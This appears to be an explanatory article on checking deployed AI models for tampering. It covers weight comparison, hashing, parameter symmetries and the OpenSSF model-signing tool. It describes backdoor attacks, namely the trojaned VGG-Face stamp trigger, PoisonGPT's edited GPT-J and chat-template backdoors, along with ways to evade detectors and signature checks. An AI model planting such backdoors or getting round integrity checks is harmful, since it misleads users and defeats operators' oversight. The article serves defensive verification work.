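# Checking a deployed AI model for tampering by comparing its weights or hashing its files

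## What it takes to check a model's weights

Companies and researchers who train AI models usually send copies elsewhere, such as to phones, cameras, rented servers and customers who download a file. Anyone who gains write access to a copy can alter it. Integrity checking tests whether a deployed model is still the one its creator released. The most direct method is to read the model's weights, the numbers stored in it, and compare them with the originals. The verifier, the party that wants to know whether the model has changed, may be its creator, the firm that operates it or a customer.

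In *TamperNN*, a paper on detecting altered neural networks, Le Merrer and Trédan (2019) treat any action on a model's weights as an attack if someone other than the model's creator or operator performs it. This broad notion of tampering suits the subject because comparing weights can reveal a change but not a motive.

### Weights are data

A neural network turns an input into an output by long chains of multiplication and addition. The weights are the numbers it multiplies by, and training adjusts them until the outputs are good. VGG16, an image classifier that Le Merrer and Trédan used in their experiments, has 138,357,544 weights, and large language models have billions. The weights can't be used without the architecture, which specifies how many layers the network has and where each weight goes. A configuration file records the architecture's settings. A language model also needs a tokenizer,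 which cuts text into the numbered pieces (tokens) that the network takes as input.

Distributors often pack all of this together. *Inference-Time Backdoors via Chat Templates* (2026) explains that a file in GGUF, a single-file format for compressed open models, holds the weights, the architecture parameters, the tokenizer configuration and a chat template. The template, which users generally regard as formatting, is a small program that arranges a conversation into the token format the model learned in training. The software that runs the model executes the template before any user's text reaches the network, so a changed template can change the model's behaviour while every weight stays the same. A verifier who checks only the weights would miss this, so the check needs to cover the whole bundle.

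A person can also learn much less from reading a model's weights than from reading a program's source code. If someone adds a line to a program that skips the password check for one user name, a programmer who compares the old and new versions will find the line and can usually say what it does. Comparing two sets of weights may yield forty million tiny differences, such as 0.0132 where the original had 0.0129, and none of them means anything on its own because the model's behaviour arises from all the weights together. Le Merrer and Trédan call weights "implicit" for this reason. In a toy demonstration, they shifted the first-layer weights of a small network by 0.1, which moved the boundary between its two classes enough to misclassify some inputs. Nobody could have told from the size of the shift alone which inputs those would be.

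Researchers have started to find ways to interpret changes in a model's weights. In *Learning to Interpret Weight Differences in Language Models*, Goel, Kim and colleagues (2025) made 4,760 small modifications to a language model, each giving it a favourite topic that it revealed only after a secret trigger phrase. They used 4,660 of these to train an adapter, an add-on set of weights that makes a modified model describe its own modification. On the remaining 100, the descriptions scored 4.76 on a five-point scale of closeness to the true topic, against 1.21 when the modified models were asked the same question without the adapter. However, an adapter trained on one kind of task was close to useless on the other kind the team tried, which was summarising news that a model had learned.

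Other methods analyse the difference between the two models' weights. *Watch the Weights* (2025) extracts the directions in which the weights changed most and finds that these correlate strongly with newly acquired behaviours. According to *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (2026), that method flags between 56% and 100% of the prompts that set off a backdoor (a hidden behaviour activated by a trigger), with at most 1% false alarms, but only where the behaviour also occurs in its calibration data. Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin (2026), in *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses*, translate the weight difference into vocabulary. Their best method placed a token naming the backdoor among its top ten in 11 of 12 settings. They also show that someone who anticipates such methods when altering the model can hide the backdoor from them.

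A verifier can now sometimes get a hint of what a change does, but cannot count on it. All three methods need the original weights as well as the altered ones, so they come after a comparison and do not replace it. Establishing only that the weights changed is much easier and requires no understanding of neural networks.

### Comparing copies and comparing digests

System administrators faced the same problem with ordinary files decades ago. *The Design and Implementation of Tripwire* (Kim and Spafford, 1993) describes a program that checks files on Unix computers for unauthorised changes. Kim and Spafford wrote the program in response to repeated break-ins on the early internet. They considered two ways to detect changes, and both apply to weights.

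A verifier can keep a full reference copy of the weights and compare it with the deployed version number by number. This shows exactly what changed, but it takes a good deal of time and as much storage as the model itself. Kim and Spafford observed that in many cases it is enough to know that something changed, and then a short fingerprint can replace the copy. For VGG16, at four bytes a weight, the full copy takes about 553 megabytes and the fingerprint takes 32 bytes.

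The fingerprint comes from a cryptographic hash function, which takes data of any length and returns a digest of fixed length, 256 bits for the widely used SHA-256. The same input always gives the same digest, while flipping a single bit of the input changes about half the bits of the digest. *Sentry* (Gan and Ghodsi, 2025), a paper on checking models as they load onto graphics processors, lists two of the security properties that such functions should have. Collision resistance means nobody can feasibly find two different inputs with the same digest, and preimage resistance means nobody can feasibly find an input that produces a given digest.

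Model checking relies mostly on a related property, second-preimage resistance, which means that nobody can feasibly find a different input with the same digest as a given input. A tamperer faces this problem because the original weights are fixed, the verifier holds their digest, and the altered weights must hash to the same value. Kim and Spafford put the average search at 2ⁿ⁻¹ attempts for an n-bit digest, or roughly 6 × 10⁷⁶ for 256 bits.

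Collision resistance matters when the verifier does not trust whoever supplied the original. A dishonest supplier could try to prepare a harmless model and a backdoored one that share a digest, submit the harmless one for approval and ship the other. Finding any two files that share a digest takes far fewer attempts than matching a given digest, but for a 256-bit digest it still takes about 2¹²⁸, which is out of reach. Tripwire by default used MD5 together with another function called Snefru. Cryptographers have since learned to produce MD5 collisions with little computation, so MD5 is no longer suitable for this kind of check.

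Differing digests prove that the deployed file differs from the original, because identical files always produce identical digests. Matching digests mean, for practical purposes, that the files are identical, though they are not strict proof. There are infinitely many possible files and only 2²⁵⁶ digests, so other files with the same digest must exist. But an accidental change has only about a 1 in 2²⁵⁶ chance of producing one of them, and producing one deliberately would require the hopeless search described above.

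A verifier can't tell from a differing digest where the weights changed or by how much, because a single flipped bit and an entirely different model produce digests that look equally unlike the original's. To find out, someone has to fetch the full copy.

A plain checksum, like a cryptographic hash, is a short number computed from a file, and people easily confuse the two. The simplest kind of checksum adds up all the bytes and keeps the last 16 bits of the total. If a failing disk corrupts one byte, the sum changes and reveals the error. But an adversary can raise one byte by five and lower another by five, which leaves the sum unchanged. The cyclic redundancy check (CRC), a more elaborate checksum designed to catch bit errors in data streams, has the same weakness. Kim and Spafford searched for altered versions of a 47-kilobyte Unix login program that had the same length and CRC as the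 original. On an ordinary workstation of the time, they found one for a 16-bit CRC in 0.42 seconds, and they put the time for a 32-bit CRC at four hours. An adversary didn't even need to search, because the method for running a CRC backwards was already well understood and tools for it were in circulation.

They ran 130 workstations for several weeks to search for a match to Snefru's 128-bit digests. The machines produced 17 million digests and no match, but that is a vanishingly small fraction of the possible values, so the experiment is little evidence of how strong Snefru was. Their survey of accidental collisions is more informative. Among 254,686 real files, the 16-bit CRC produced tens of thousands of collisions, the 32-bit CRC produced five, and the three 128-bit functions produced none. A 32-bit checksum is thus quite good at catching accidental changes, but anyone who wants to can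 defeat it deliberately.

### What every check presupposes

The mathematics of hashing is dependable, but an intruder who cannot forge a digest will look for a way around the comparison. The verifier therefore has to secure four conditions that hashing cannot guarantee.

The reference must be trustworthy. Kim and Spafford warned that an intruder who can change the database of stored fingerprints can subvert the whole scheme. They advised building the database on an isolated machine from a clean copy of the operating system, then moving it to read-only media. Anyone may read a digest, so long as nobody can replace it. The danger comes during a legitimate update, when the administrator has to unlock the database and an intruder could add their own entry. The same applies when a model's creator publishes a new version. A digital signature helps because it lets the verifier confirm who vouched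 for a digest.

The verifier must be able to read the model that is actually running. Le Merrer and Trédan mention hashing either the weights or the region of memory that holds the model, and point out that both require direct access. The verifier lacks that access when the model is inside a device it cannot open, or on a remote machine that only answers queries. In those cases it can use remote attestation, which is a signed report from the remote machine, or black-box checks, which examine only the model's answers. Even a verifier with full access can easily check the wrong thing. The file on disk may be intact while the copy in memory is not, or the server may have loaded a different file.

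The checking program must also be unaltered, because a doctored checker can print "no changes" whatever it finds. Kim and Spafford made Tripwire self-contained because a checker that relies on standard utilities to compare or checksum files fails as soon as an intruder replaces those utilities. They also told administrators to always run the protected original from read-only media.

Another approach puts the check inside the software being protected. Christian Collberg and Clark Thomborson's survey *Watermarking, tamper-proofing, and obfuscation* (2002) covers three defences for software makers: obfuscation against reverse engineering, watermarking against piracy, and tamper-proofing against unauthorised modification. Tamper-proofing in their sense aims to make modified software stop working, whereas Tripwire only reports the change. Their slides on an earlier version of the survey, *Watermarking,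 Tamper-Proofing and Obfuscation* (2000), describe adding integrity-checking code that almost always makes a modified object unusable. Weights can't run such code because they are only numbers, so the program that loads them has to do the checking, and somebody then has to check that program. One common way to end this chain of checks is to rely on hardware. *A Survey of Anti-Tamper Technologies* describes a tamper-resistant processor that verifies every piece of hardware and software from the moment the machine starts, though the verifier then has to trust the processor's maker.

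Finally, timing matters because a check cannot detect changes made after it runs. The interval between checking the weights and using them is the time-of-check gap. Administrators ran Tripwire on a schedule; Kim and Spafford gave the example of a quick CRC every hour and the slower cryptographic functions once a day. An intruder who knows the schedule can make changes between runs. Gan and Ghodsi argue that insider attacks call for regular checks of a model, ideally before every use. How often this is practical depends on how long it takes to hash several gigabytes.

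### Unchanged is not the same as safe

By late 1993 Kim and Spafford estimated that several thousand sites were using Tripwire, and administrators had written to them about what it found. Several alarms exposed intruders. Others came from colleagues who had updated files without telling anyone, and at least one came from a failing disk. An alarm shows only that something changed, so a person then has to find out who or what changed it. That should be somewhat easier with weights than with an operating system, whose logs and settings change all day, because a released model should stay the same until its creator issues a new one.

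Even a clean result shows only that the model matches its reference copy, which may itself be compromised. Gan and Ghodsi's design has to assume that the party who signs a model is secure, because a digest records whatever bytes the model had when the digest was computed. If the creator's training data planted a backdoor in the original model, every faithful copy will pass. Gan and Ghodsi cite the case of an intern who sabotaged internal models at ByteDance, the Chinese technology company. A check against an earlier digest could expose that kind of sabotage if it altered finished weights. If the company had taken its reference digest after the sabotage, the same check would have passed the damaged model and flagged a repaired version as altered.

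## A trojaned face-recognition model compared with its original

Outsiders rarely get to see both the original and the altered model in a case of tampering, but they can with VGG-Face, a public face-recognition network. In *Trojaning Attack on Neural Networks*, Liu, Ma and colleagues (2018) planted a backdoor in it, which they call a trojan. They released the altered models on a page that also points to the original, so anyone can download and compare both.

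### What ordinary testing would show

VGG-Face recognises 2,622 people. The trojaned version still recognises most of them, but a small semi-transparent stamp on a photograph makes it identify almost anyone as the actor A.J. Buckley. Liu and colleagues did not have the original training data, so they started from the downloaded model, kept its architecture and retrained only the layers after a chosen inner layer. According to their release notes, that layer was FC6 in the published face models. FC6 is the first of three fully connected layers at the end of the network, so the changes should be in the last two, FC7 and FC8, which hold about 27.5 million of the model's 145 million weights.

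The attack added 2.35% to the test errors on average across several models, including ones for speech and age recognition. Le Merrer and Trédan quote this average as the figure for VGG-Face, the face model. VGG-Face's drop in accuracy depended on the shape of the stamp. The original scored about 78% on its own test data, and the trojaned versions scored 75.4% with a stamp shaped like the Apple logo, 74.8% with a watermark and 71.7% with a square. On a separate public collection of faces, the square version lost 2.6 points and the other two lost nothing.

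A customer who had the original test images and knew the original score might notice a drop of six points. Most customers would try the model on their own photographs and see little or no difference. A good score doesn't show that a model is clean either, because Liu and colleagues also produced trojaned models that scored higher than their originals. A trojaned VGG16 gained 2.7 points on a public image benchmark, though they note that such gains may only reflect overfitting to the test data. The square and watermark stamps both triggered the trojan on every face they tried from the separate collection.

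Liu and colleagues remarked in their conference slides that no mechanism existed for validating a shared neural network. They had in mind an attacker who downloads a public model, alters it and republishes it, so that later users never see the original. They suggested that those users look at the model's mistakes, since one name accounted for far more of the trojaned face model's errors than any other. A verifier who has the original can compare the weights directly, without collecting mistakes.

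### Comparing the models tensor by tensor

A model file stores its weights in tensors, which are blocks of numbers, each with a name and a shape. FC8, for example, has a 2,622 by 4,096 matrix of weights and a list of 2,622 biases, the constants that its units add to their weighted sums. Biases count as weights here because training sets them too.

The verifier first lists the tensors in both files and pairs those with the same name and shape. Each of VGG-Face's 16 layers with weights has two tensors, a matrix or block of filters and a list of biases, for a total of 32. If a tensor is missing or has a different shape, the verifier has found a change and should investigate it before going on.

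The next step is to subtract each original tensor from its deployed counterpart, entry by entry. Three numbers summarise the result for each tensor, and the verifier can add them up or combine them for each layer:

- the number of entries that changed
- the largest change in any single entry
- the Euclidean distance, √Σ(w′ᵢ − wᵢ)², where wᵢ is an original weight and w′ᵢ is the deployed one

Reporting the number of changed weights and the largest change alongside the distance is useful because very different changes can have the same distance. Shifting 10,000 weights by 0.001 each gives a distance of 0.1, and so does shifting one weight by 0.1. The count and the largest change distinguish these two cases.

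Counting changed weights by subtraction can miss a change, because computers store zero in two forms, +0 and −0, and subtracting one from the other gives zero although their bits differ. A verifier who wants to catch every change should count the entries whose stored bits differ, and use subtraction only to measure how much the values changed.

Comparing the trojaned VGG-Face with its original should show no change in the thirteen convolutional layers or FC6, but changes in FC7 and FC8. This pattern, which a hash of the whole file would not reveal, suggests that somebody retrained the end of the network. It doesn't show why, because engineers often retrain the same layers to adapt a face model to a new group of people.

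Comparing the FC8 matrix row by row might suggest whom the trojan impersonates. Each row is used to compute one person's score, and Liu and colleagues explain that their retraining particularly affects the weights tied to the impersonated person. If one row has changed much more than the rest, the verifier can investigate the person it corresponds to. This is only a hint, because an honest update that improves the recognition of one person could look similar.

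Knowing where a model has changed is most useful when the verifier expects some changes. Liu and colleagues took an age-recognition model that they had trojaned from an early layer onwards and retrained its final layers to recognise gender, as a customer might. The retrained model was right on 76.2% of ordinary photographs but only 56.0% of stamped ones, while a clean model retrained the same way was right on 74.8% of stamped photographs. The customer's retraining changes the file's digest, so a mismatch with the original would be expected. A tensor-by-tensor comparison would also show changes in middle layers that the customer never retrained.

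Comparing weights requires a full reference copy, which for VGG-Face takes about 580 megabytes. Storing a model of this size is cheap, but secrecy may be a bigger obstacle, because anyone who holds the reference copy has the model, whereas a company can publish a digest without revealing it. One compromise is to publish a digest for each tensor. For VGG-Face, 32 digests take up 1,024 bytes and show which tensors changed, though not by how much.

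Even with the full copy, the size of a change is a poor guide to the harm it does. In *PromptLA*, a paper on detecting altered image generators from their pictures, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024) added increasing amounts of random noise to the weights of Stable Diffusion 1.5. As the Euclidean distance from the original rose from 110 to 386, the score of one version of their detector rose from 0.73 to a perfect 1, where 0.5 is random guessing. Larger changes of this kind were easier to detect from outside. But they found no measure that worked across different kinds of change, and they concluded that distance between weights is not conclusive. A verifier should therefore not set a threshold below which changes count as harmless. A trojan's maker wants a small effect on ordinary inputs and a large one on stamped inputs, and a single distance cannot separate the two.

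### Reading only a sample

Sometimes reading every weight is too slow, for instance over a poor connection to a device. The verifier can then read a random sample and compare it with the same positions in the reference copy. Suppose that m of the model's N weights changed and the verifier reads k of them. Each reading misses the changes with probability 1 − m/N, so the probability that at least one reading finds a change is about

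1 − (1 − m/N)ᵏ.

This is approximate because it allows the verifier to read the same weight twice. Reading k different weights does slightly better, but the difference is negligible when k is a small fraction of N.

If 1% of the weights changed, 459 readings give a 99% chance of detection, however large the model is. Retraining usually changes far more than that. If it altered every weight in FC7 and FC8 of VGG-Face, about 19% of the total, 22 readings would be enough. Sampling breaks down when the changes are few:

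| Weights changed | Random readings for a 99% chance of detection |
|---|---|
| 19% | 22 |
| 1% | 459 |
| 0.01% | about 46,000 |
| one weight among VGG16's 138,357,544 | about 137 million |

In the last case, a million readings would have only about a 0.7% chance of finding the change. To reach 99%, the verifier would have to read 99% of the model, and reading all of it to compute a digest would take little more work.

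A verifier is more likely to catch a change concentrated in a small tensor if it samples each tensor separately. Altering all 2,622 biases in FC8 would change less than 0.002% of VGG-Face, and a sample spread evenly over the whole model would need about 255,000 readings to have a 99% chance of finding the change. Taking up to 459 readings from each of the 32 tensors requires fewer than 15,000 in total and gives at least a 99% chance of catching any change that affects 1% or more of a tensor, including the FC8 change. The sampled positions must be unpredictable, because an attacker who knew them in advance could avoid changing those weights.

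Comparing a sample of the weights is a reasonable quick way to check whether a model has been retrained or is the wrong one. It offers little protection against an attacker who can do damage by changing only a few weights.

### Different weights that compute the same function

So far, a change in the weights has been a reason to suspect a change in behaviour. But some changes make no difference to what the model computes. A network with one input and two hidden units is enough to show this. Each unit multiplies the input x by an incoming weight, adds its bias and applies ReLU, a function that replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves the others as they are. The network then multiplies each result by an outgoing weight and adds them up:

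f(x) = a₁ · ReLU(w₁x + b₁) + a₂ · ReLU(w₂x + b₂)

Suppose the first unit has incoming weight 3, bias 1 and outgoing weight 2, and the second has incoming weight −1, bias 4 and outgoing weight 5. For x = 1, the first unit contributes 2 × (3 + 1) = 8 and the second contributes 5 × (−1 + 4) = 15, for a total of 23. The table shows the effect of swapping the units, or of doubling the first unit's incoming weight and bias and halving its outgoing weight.

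| Version | First unit (w, b, a) | Second unit (w, b, a) | f(1) | f(−1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 3, 1, 2 | −1, 4, 5 | 23 | 25 |
| Units swapped | −1, 4, 5 | 3, 1, 2 | 23 | 25 |
| First unit rescaled | 6, 2, 1 | −1, 4, 5 | 23 | 25 |

All three versions also agree for every other x. Swapping the units doesn't change the output because the order of addition doesn't matter. Rescaling doesn't change it either, because doubling a number before ReLU doubles the result, and the halved outgoing weight cancels this out. The bias has to double along with the incoming weight, or the first unit would contribute 7 instead of 8 at x = 1. The three lists of numbers still differ, so their digests differ too.

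Mathematicians call such changes symmetries. *Parameter Symmetries Determine Representational Geometry in Overparameterized Nonlinear Networks* (2026) gives the general form for a hidden layer of any width. The units can be in any order, and each unit's incoming weights and bias can be multiplied by any positive number α if its outgoing weights are divided by α. A negative α would not work because ReLU treats positive and negative inputs differently. A layer of 4,096 units, such as FC7 in VGG-Face, has 4,096! possible orders, a number with about 13,000 digits.

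Li, Wang and Liew (2023), in *Linear Functionality Equivalence Attack against Deep Neural Network Watermarks*, extend both reordering and rescaling to convolutional layers. They also show that rescaling requires ReLU or a closely related function, so only reordering works with smoother functions such as the sigmoid. They apply these changes to watermarks, which some companies hide in a model's weights to prove later that a copy is theirs. Most methods for reading a watermark rely on the order of the units. A thief can make almost all such watermarks unreadable by reordering or rescaling the units, and the model still works just as well.

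### When to disregard a symmetry

Zhang and colleagues build symmetries into their rule for a verifier with full access. The verifier first removes the structural symmetries from both models, then hashes the weights and compares the results:

hash(f_m) ≠ hash(f_0) ⇒ f_m ≠ f_0

Here f_0 is the original model and f_m is the suspect model. A different hash then indicates that the models themselves differ, not just how their weights were saved.

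Zhang and colleagues state this rule in passing and focus on models whose weights they cannot read. A verifier could apply the rule by converting every model to a standard form. *Functional Similarity Metric for Neural Networks* (2026) also normalises weights before comparing networks. In the two-unit example, the verifier could rescale each unit until its incoming weight is 1 or −1, then sort the units by that weight. The unit (3, 1, 2) becomes (1, ⅓, 6), and so does its rescaled version (6, 2, 1). The unit (−1, 4, 5) stays the same and comes first. All three versions in the table become the same list, so they have the same digest.

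This is harder with real models because computers round. Doubling and halving are normally exact, but multiplying a weight by 3 and later dividing by 3 may change its last digit and therefore the digest. The verifier could round the normalised weights before hashing them, but this would hide some small real changes, while others that crossed a rounding boundary would still change the digest.

An integrity check needs a cryptographic hash. For hashing weights, Zhang and colleagues cite *Perceptual Hash of Neural Networks* (Zhu, Zhou and colleagues, 2022), whose method gives related networks similar codes so that a search can find them. *Graph-Embedded Structure-Aware Perceptual Hashing for Neural Network Protection and Piracy Detection* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) uses the idea to track down pirated copies. Such a hash is unsuitable for detecting tampering because a trojaned model is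 closely related to its original and should get a similar code.

The standard form also doesn't remove every harmless difference. According to *Reverse-Engineering Deep ReLU Networks* (2019), some ReLU networks have equivalents that reordering and rescaling can't produce. *Not all solutions are created equal* (2026) lists several more ways to rewrite a network without changing its function, such as adding a unit whose outgoing weights are all zero. Adding a unit changes a tensor's shape, so the verifier would notice it at the first step of the comparison.

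Another item on the same list is more dangerous to disregard. If the input data never vary in some direction, anyone can change how the first layer responds to that direction without affecting the results on those data. But a backdoor's trigger is the kind of input that ordinary data do not contain. A verifier should disregard only changes that preserve the output for every possible input, as reordering and rescaling do.

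Whether to ignore even these differences depends on what the verifier wants to know. Zhang and colleagues consider a customer licensed to use an image generator without modifying it, whose copy starts to produce illegal pictures. The publisher wants to show that the customer altered the model's behaviour. If the customer's software had only reordered some units, a plain digest would differ even though the model still computed the function the publisher supplied. Removing the symmetries before computing the digest prevents a false accusation. The same applies to ownership disputes and to cases where authorised software rearranges the weights for speed.

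For a copy that should match the release exactly, any change should count as tampering. This follows from Le Merrer and Trédan's broad definition, and it also makes practical sense. An unauthorised reordering of the units, even a harmless one, proves that someone had write access and could have done something worse. The reordering may also have a purpose, such as destroying a watermark.

The verifier can start with the plain digest, which is quick and has no rounding problem, and treat any mismatch as an alarm. If the full reference copy is available, normalising both models can help explain the alarm. If the differences disappear, someone reordered or rescaled the model without changing what it computes. The trojaned VGG-Face would still differ from the original, because reordering or rescaling the original would not make it mistake a stamped photograph of Jennifer Lopez for A.J. Buckley.

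## A signed model release

Most people who download a model have no original to compare it with. They can compare its hash with a digest on the download page, but an attacker who can replace the model there can probably replace the digest too. A digital signature lets them detect a replaced digest. The publisher signs the original digest with a private key, and anyone with the matching public key can confirm that the publisher signed it. An attacker without the private key cannot produce a valid signature for a new digest.

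Software companies have long signed their programs this way. The Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), an industry body, adapted the practice to AI models and released version 1.0 of its model-signing tool in April 2025. *Launch of Model Signing v1.0* (Maruseac, Sablotny and colleagues, 2025) explains that the team that trains a model is usually not the team that deploys it. Public hubs such as Hugging Face and Kaggle, where many models are shared, give no indication that an upload matches what its trainers intended. In June 2025 the project set out its file format in a specification, OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS), so that other tools could use it.

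Kalu and Davis (2025) argue in *Why Software Signing (Still) Matters* that signatures are necessary even when a hub is well run, because the hub's security controls don't protect copies stored elsewhere. Companies keep local mirrors, users upload copies to other sites, and some organisations carry files by hand to networks with no internet connection. The recipient of such a copy can still check the publisher's signature.

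### From three files to one signature

Suppose a publisher releases a model as three files, which hold the weights, the configuration and the tokenizer. The publisher runs the signing tool on the folder, and the tool does four things:

1. It hashes every file. For very large files it can hash separate portions, called shards, in parallel.
2. It writes a manifest, which lists the path and digest of each file.
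3. It signs the manifest.
4. It saves the manifest and the signature in a new file, along with the information needed to check the signature, such as a certificate.

The new file is a detached signature, stored beside the model so that the model's own files stay unchanged. The Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI), another industry group, recommends this arrangement in *Signing ML Artifacts* (2025). Storing the signature inside the model would require changing every model format, and new formats keep appearing.

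If the publisher signed each file separately, an attacker could combine files from different releases. An old tokenizer and new weights, for example, would each have a valid signature, even though the publisher never meant them to be used together. Red Hat's *Model authenticity and transparency with Sigstore* (2025) gives this as a reason for signing the manifest as a whole. A single digest over all the files would also prevent such mixtures, but a user who needed only one file would have to hash all of them. With a manifest, the user can check its signature and then hash only the files they need.

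To verify a release, the tool checks the signature on the manifest, checks that the signer is the one the user expects, and hashes the files on disk again to compare them with the signed digests. CoSAI advises users to confirm the signer's identity before checking the digests. According to the documentation in Sigstore's *model_signing*, verification has no default setting. The user must supply a key, a certificate or an identity because the tool cannot determine whom they trust.

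### Three attempts at tampering

The three-file model shows why all three parts are necessary. In this example, the signed manifest records digests beginning with 7c1e for the weights, 04b9 for the configuration and e25d for the tokenizer (the values are invented).

| What the attacker does | Signature on the manifest | Signer | Files against the manifest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Changes one byte of the weights | Valid | The publisher | **Weights differ** |
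| Adds a fourth file | Valid | The publisher | **Fourth file not listed** |
| Replaces the weights and signs a new manifest | Valid for the attacker's key | **A stranger** | All match |

In the first case, the digest of the weights now begins with, say, 91fa, which doesn't match the 7c1e listed in the manifest. The attacker could edit the manifest to list 91fa, but then the publisher's signature on it would no longer be valid.

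The second attack changes none of the original files, so every listed digest still matches. The tool catches the attack because it builds a fresh manifest from the whole folder, which has four entries where the signed manifest has three. The check fails for the same reason when a file is missing. Red Hat demonstrated this by signing one of IBM's Granite language models and then deleting its configuration file. The tool reported a "signature mismatch", although the signature was intact and only the list of files had changed.

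In the third case, the stranger's manifest correctly describes the altered files and the stranger's signature on it is genuine, so only the check on the signer exposes the attack. If the user supplied the publisher's public key, the signature fails verification. If the user supplied an identity instead, the tool finds a different name on the certificate.

An attacker might also delete the signature file. Verification then can't succeed, but a user who is used to unsigned models may load the model anyway. Signing therefore protects people only if they refuse to load models that should have a signature but don't.

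The tool also doesn't protect against an attacker who offers an older release that the publisher signed, perhaps one with a known flaw, because the signature, signer and digests are all correct. In *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification*, Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues (2025) say they hope to add details such as the model's version to the format. Meanwhile, a user who needs a particular version can keep a record of its digests. CoSAI suggests computing one root digest from the whole manifest, which would make this record very short.

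### Ignoring unsigned files

Rejecting every unlisted file can be a nuisance, because downloaded folders collect files unrelated to the model. Git, the version-control system that Hugging Face uses, leaves its own records in the folder. The signing tool skips these by default, and users can name other paths to skip. The instructions for Granite in IBM's *Signature verification* list two such paths. Sigstore's *model_signing.hashing* advises using the same exclusions for signing and verification.

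A broader option ignores every file that the manifest doesn't list. The check then shows only that the listed files are intact, so the attacker's fourth file passes. That file is harmless if the software that loads the model never opens it. But if the software looks for an optional file, such as a separate chat template, the attacker can supply one and change the model's behaviour. The extra file could also be in pickle, a Python format that can run code when a program opens it. Skipping a few named paths is safer, provided that the loading software doesn't read them.

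### Keys, certificates and a public log

The check on the signer is only as good as the user's knowledge of whom to expect. OMS supports several ways to establish this.

The simplest way to sign a release is with a key pair. The publisher guards the private key, if possible inside a hardware device that it never leaves, and gives out the public key. Each user needs a way to get the genuine public key. Anyone who steals the private key can sign anything, and users will accept it until the publisher warns them.

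A certificate is a statement, signed by a certificate authority, that a public key belongs to a particular organisation. A user who trusts the authority can accept keys from many publishers without collecting each key separately. OMS also allows self-signed certificates, for which no outside party has confirmed who owns the key. The published commands for verifying with a certificate let the user specify which certificates to trust but not which signer to expect, so the method seems safest with an authority that serves only the expected publisher.

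By default, the tool uses Sigstore, a set of free, open-source signing services. The signer logs in with a Google, GitHub or Microsoft account, and an automated training job can prove its identity in a similar way. Sigstore's certificate authority, Fulcio, issues a certificate that ties a fresh key to that identity. According to Sigstore's *Taming the Wild West of ML*, the certificate lasts just long enough to sign one model, so there is no long-lived key to steal. To verify the model, the user supplies the expected identity, such as an email address, and the login provider that confirmed it.

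Sigstore also records each signing in Rekor, a public log from which entries cannot be removed. The signature file includes the entry's timestamp and a proof that the entry is in the log. Most people will download the model after the certificate has expired, so they need the timestamp to confirm that the signing took place while the certificate was valid.

The log can also expose misuse of an identity. If an intruder takes over a publisher's GitHub account and signs a trojaned model, verification succeeds because the identity is correct. But signing this way adds an entry to the public log, unlike signing with an ordinary stolen key, so the publisher can find a signing that it never made. Sigstore gives the similar example of a rogue insider who releases models in the company's name.

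This works only if somebody reads the log. Sigstore's *model-signing 1.1.1* (2025) tells publishers to watch the log for their own identity, and in October 2025 the project was still developing a monitor to do this for them. Google (2025) says the log prevents split-view attacks, in which different users receive different models. That seems too strong, because if someone with access to the publisher's identity signs two versions, both are logged and both pass verification. Someone watching the log could discover the second version, but a user who checks only their own download will not notice it.

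### PoisonGPT and the look-alike publisher

In 2023 the French company Mithril Security showed how easily an altered model could reach the public. It edited the weights of GPT-J, an open language model from the research group EleutherAI, so that the model named Yuri Gagarin as the first man on the Moon but answered most other questions much as before. The company uploaded the altered model to Hugging Face under the publisher name "EleuterAI", without the "h", and called the demonstration PoisonGPT.

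OMS did not exist then, but if EleutherAI had used it to sign GPT-J and Mithril had released the edited model with the original signature file, the weights would not have matched their digest. Mithril could have avoided this mismatch by signing a new manifest under its own identity. The digests and the signature would then have been correct, and only checking that the signer was EleutherAI would have exposed the model.

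A user could still have defeated that check by accident, by copying the expected identity from the wrong page. Verification would then have succeeded, because the look-alike publisher had signed the model. A badge showing only that a model has a valid signature would have the same weakness. Users need to get the identity from a source they already trust and store it, so that a program can compare the names exactly and catch a difference that a person may overlook, such as a missing "h".

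PoisonGPT suggests that signing protects users who verify the signature and know whose it should be, but does little for people who trust whatever name appears on the page. CoSAI's claim that signing completely eliminates the risk of a malicious distributor altering a model therefore seems too broad.

### Harm done before signing

If someone inside EleutherAI had made the same edit before the release, EleutherAI would have signed the edited weights and every check would have passed. Google acknowledges that its guarantee holds only if nobody has compromised the infrastructure that trains the model.

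The SolarWinds attack, discovered in 2020, illustrates tampering before signing better than it illustrates the effects of leaked signing keys, which is what CoSAI cites it for. Intruders inserted malicious code while SolarWinds was building its network-management software, and the company's normal process then signed the result, so customers who checked the signature found it genuine.

Publishers can shorten the period in which such tampering goes unnoticed. CoSAI recommends signing a model as soon as training ends and again at publication. If an insider alters the weights in between, the digests in the two manifests will differ. Comparing them doesn't help if the damage happened during training, or if the publisher legitimately changed the weights and nobody can say exactly what the change should have been.

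CoSAI also proposes that publishers sign claims about a model's provenance and properties. A provenance claim would record the process and inputs that produced the model, and a property claim might record its score on a benchmark. After an incident, investigators could use provenance claims to find every model trained on a contaminated dataset. A signature shows who made a claim but doesn't prove that the claim is true. CoSAI acknowledges this and proposes that users stop trusting signers caught making false claims.

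### Who signs and who checks

NVIDIA was an early adopter. It has signed every model it publishes in NGC, its online catalogue, since March 2025, according to its *Bringing Verifiable Trust to AI Models*. Signed models carry a badge, and customers can verify them with the OpenSSF tool and NVIDIA's public certificate. Customers who follow the instructions download the certificate from the same service as the models. An attacker who controlled that service could replace both, so a cautious customer would keep a copy of the certificate and compare it with any later one.

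Other publishers have been more tentative. IBM provides signatures for Granite but describes signing as experimental. Google called version 1.0 of the tool stable, but version 1.1.1, from October 2025, was still labeled "alpha" in its package listing. CoSAI's paper, which its governing board approved in September 2025, treats a signature on the finished files as the first of three maturity levels. The second level adds links between a model and the models it derives from, and the third adds detailed records of how developers made it.

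Signing practice in 2026 appears to be inconsistent. *Conjunctive Poisoning in AI Supply-Chain Applications* (2026) reports that publishers on open hubs rarely sign whole releases, which leaves templates and configuration unprotected. Many people also run compressed conversions made by third parties. The original publisher's signature does not cover these conversions, as Liu and Tsai (2026) point out in *What You Sign Is Not What You Run*.

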